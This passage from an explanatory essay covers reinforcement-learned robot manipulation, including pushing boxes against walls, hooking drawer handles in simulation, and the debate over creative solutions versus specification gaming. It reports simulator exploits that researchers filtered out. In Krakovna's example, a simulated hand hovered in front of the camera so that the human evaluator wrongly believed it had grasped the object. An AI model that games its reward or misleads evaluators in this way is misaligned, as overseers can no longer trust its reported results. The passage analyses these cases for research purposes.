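The target grasp is fixed to the box and moves with it, much as the target moved with the toppled table in Irpan's story, but Zhou and Held wanted the arm to move its target. They deliberately put the box in a bin and gave the arm enough room to press the box against the walls. The arm learned to use the walls without a specific reward for doing so.

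In simulation, the policy reached a 100% success rate in under 4,000 episodes, or about 22 hours of movement. When the researchers removed the walls and retrained, the success rate was 0%, and the arm pushed the box off the table. When they instead removed the penalty for a grasp below the tabletop, training got stuck in a poor local optimum more often.

Two policies then ran on a physical arm. One had trained in a single fixed simulation and the other with automatic domain randomization, which varies properties such as size, density and friction over a range that widens as the policy improves. A trial counted as a success if the gripper closed on the object and lifted it.

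| Test objects | Fixed simulation | Randomized simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Box used to tune the real robot | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Same box with added weight | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Three other boxes | 7 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Toy bag | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Bottle, and container in two positions | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Total | 33 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

This is strong evidence that using the wall works in reality. Both policies used similar strategies and did well on the box used for tuning, so the policy from the fixed simulation seems to have failed on other objects because it was brittle, not because using the wall depended on a simulator error.

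MuJoCo's default settings sometimes produced unrealistic contacts, so Zhou and Held halved the physics time step to 1 ms and added solver iterations that reduce slipping.

The reward has no penalty for pressing too hard. Zhou and Held instead limited the force with a compliant controller, which gives way when the gripper meets resistance. In early experiments with a stiffer controller, the robot deformed the object and the bin's surface.

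### Pushing to a wall or a table edge

Zhou and Held started the box close to a wall. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity*, started theirs near the middle of a table, so their robot first had to push it to a wall or a table edge. They used an arm with a five-fingered hand, controlled by four networks. A planner uses the scene to select either a wall or an edge, along with a target position. One policy pushes the object there. A second policy flips the object up against the wall and catches it, and a third grips the part that overhangs the edge.

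The pushing policy earns reward for bringing the object to the planned position and for keeping the hand beside it. This is close to FetchPush, except that the push prepares for a grasp. *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained pushes mainly on how much they were expected to help a later grasp, which leaves little incentive for pushes that don't help.

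For each task, Wang and colleagues ran 10 physical trials with each of five objects and counted a trial as a success when the hand held the object steadily above 10 cm. The robot succeeded in 45 of 50 trials at the wall, 39 at the front edge and 32 at the left edge. By contrast, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Pushing and Grasping Objects from Ungraspable Poses* that pushing flat objects to the table edge outperformed a method that pushed them against a wall. The two systems used different robots and objects, so their results don't conflict.

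Reinforcement learning produced some behaviour that Wang and colleagues didn't want, even though they allowed pushing and wall contact. They recorded 1,000 simulated runs per task to train the network that would control the real robot, and wrote rules to remove "unnatural or dangerous behaviors" that exploited the simulator. They don't describe these behaviours or say how common they were.

A second set of trials suggests that the original policies did not rely mainly on the exploits. The researchers ran these policies in a simulation synchronized with the real robot, which copied the simulated joint movements. The robot succeeded in 48 of 60 trials at the wall and 49 of 60 at the edge. Some of the objects differed from those in the earlier trials, so these results don't measure the effect of the filtering.

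Robots can also acquire such skills without reinforcement learning. In *Flip Anything with Agentic Robotics Self-Learning* (Xie, Chen and Goldberg, 2026), an AI coding agent wrote and revised a program that makes two arms turn objects upside down. The first version only passed objects from one gripper to the other and succeeded in 89 of 360 simulated episodes. After the agent added other strategies, such as pushing an object, or standing it on its edge and toppling it, the program succeeded in 290. Further revisions raised the total to 342. The program succeeded in 6 of 9 trials on physical arms, with three objects that the agent had not used in development.

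### Handles that a finger fits through

A simulator can also make a useful movement impossible. If a designer models a drawer handle with too few convex pieces, the pieces fill the gap behind it. A robot trained on that handle can pinch it but can't hook a finger behind it.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-IKEA*, modelled 83 real handles and knobs, building each from hundreds of convex pieces to keep the gaps open. They combined these with cabinets to make 1,079 configurations, and set joint friction and damping to imitate drawers that are easy or hard to open. They then compared a scripted pinch and pull, a grasp-planning model called GraspGen and a person controlling the simulated gripper. The success rates below are for the lowest and highest of three resistance levels.

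| Handle type | Scripted pull | GraspGen | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle attached at two points | 100% → 0% | 96% → 11% | 100% → 100% |
| Knob | 100% → 0% | 69% → 0% | 100% → 38% |
| Finger-pull handle | 100% → 0% | 69% → 0% | 100% → 35% |

A pinch relies on friction, so the fingers slip if the drawer resists strongly enough. People instead put a finger through the handle or braced one against a curved surface, so the handle's shape carried the load.

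Xu and colleagues then trained a policy by reinforcement learning, and it learned to hook a finger through the handle before pulling. They also report levering, which uses the handle's shape for mechanical advantage. The policy received reward first for moving the gripper to the handle, then for closing the gripper, and only then for opening the drawer, but the reward did not specify a hook. The best saved version of the policy succeeded nearly every time at all three resistance levels, while other versions often failed at the highest level.

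According to the paper, policies trained on coarse handles pulled by friction instead of hooking the handle. This is plausible, since a finger can't pass through a filled-in gap, but the paper gives no success rates for this comparison. All the results are from simulation. They support the claim that accurate handles make hooking possible, but the paper's stronger claim, that physical fidelity is a prerequisite for robust manipulation, would need trials on real drawers.

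### Creative solution or specification gaming?

Researchers disagree about what to call an indirect solution that the designer didn't plan. Vargas and colleagues, whose simulated arm punched a box over a wall, call the punch creative. They define creativity as the ability to reach a given goal by finding new ways around obstacles without help. They chose a sparse reward partly because a more detailed one would have led the robot to "our solution to the problem". The researchers who named the "pushcut" similarly praise their robot's push of a can as efficient.

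The best argument for this view is that designers often don't know which method will work, so if they rule out the indirect ones, they may exclude one that would. Zhou and Held's policy never succeeded without walls to push against. If they had penalized every contact between the box and the bin, they might have concluded that an ordinary gripper could not do the task. Xie and colleagues' program also improved greatly once it could do more than pass objects between grippers.

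Krakovna and colleagues welcome such ingenuity in tests of learning algorithms but object to it when someone needs the task done as intended. In one of their examples, a simulated hand was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made the human evaluator think it had grasped the object when it hadn't. The researchers blame the task specification, in which they include the training environment as well as the reward. They argue that with a correct specification, the same ingenuity produces solutions that people want.

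I think both views are right, because "creative" means the designer didn't expect the behaviour and "gaming" means the designer didn't want it. The punch was unexpected but welcome, so it was creative without being gaming. One could fairly call the flipped Lego brick both, since it was unexpected and unwelcome.

The pushed can is harder to classify. RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, the documentation for a training library, describes the task as using one arm to "pick up the can" and move it beside the pot. Pushing the can passes the success check but does not match that description. However, the wording may only reflect how people usually move cans, and the researchers who trained the model were happy with the push. The case would be easier to judge if they had specified before training whether the robot had to lift the can.

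Grasping can also be the shortcut. In one task from *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026), a robot has to roll a cube over its edges repeatedly, using the table and gravity. Picking up the cube and turning it in the air would bypass the intended method. The reward penalizes lifting the cube, and the episode ends if the robot lifts it.

### The same movement in different circumstances

The three questions about purpose, physical robots and side effects can have different answers even when two movements look alike.

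| Behaviour | Achieves the purpose? | Works on a physical robot? | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a sealed can to a pot | Yes, if only its place matters | Probably, if the gripper pushes low enough | Few, perhaps scratches |
| Pushing an open, full can to a pot | Only if the contents stay in | Probably, if the push is slow and low | A possible spill |
| Bracing a box against a fixed wall | Yes, if the robot needs to hold the box | Yes, in 78 of Zhou and Held's 100 trials | Few with a compliant controller |
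| Shoving a table across the room to move a block | No, if the target is a place on the table | Perhaps, with a light table | Everything on the table moves too |

By a rough calculation, an upright can will tip instead of sliding if the gripper pushes it higher than R/μ above the table, where R is the can's radius and μ is the coefficient of friction between can and table. For a radius of 3.3 cm and a coefficient of 0.3, the limit is 11 cm, close to the top of an ordinary drinks can. On a rougher table with a coefficient of 0.6, the limit is 5.5 cm, so a push near the top would knock the can over.

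An open can may spill even if it stays upright. When the can speeds up or slows down, the liquid's surface tilts and rises at one side by R × a/g, where R is the can's radius, a is its acceleration and g is gravitational acceleration. If the liquid is 5 mm below the rim, it reaches the rim at about 1.5 m/s², ignoring sloshing. If the robot shoves the can and lets it slide to a stop with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the can slows down at 2.9 m/s² and spills. The robot can avoid this by keeping its gripper behind the can and slowing down gradually.

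A gentle push might be safer than a grasp, because the can stays on the table and the robot is less likely to tilt it. A designer who cares about spills should therefore penalize tilt and sudden acceleration, however the robot moves the can. The tilt rule in *SafeVLA-Bench* would not be enough, because it applies only to objects the robot is holding.

The wall and the table differ mainly in how firmly they are fixed. A fixed wall stays in place and pushes back on the box, so the box turns relative to the rest of the room, whereas a sliding table carries the block along with it. A robot that learned to brace boxes against a bin wall could push a stack of plates off the table if it tried the same movement against them. A designer can check for this by recording how far the supporting object moves during each episode.
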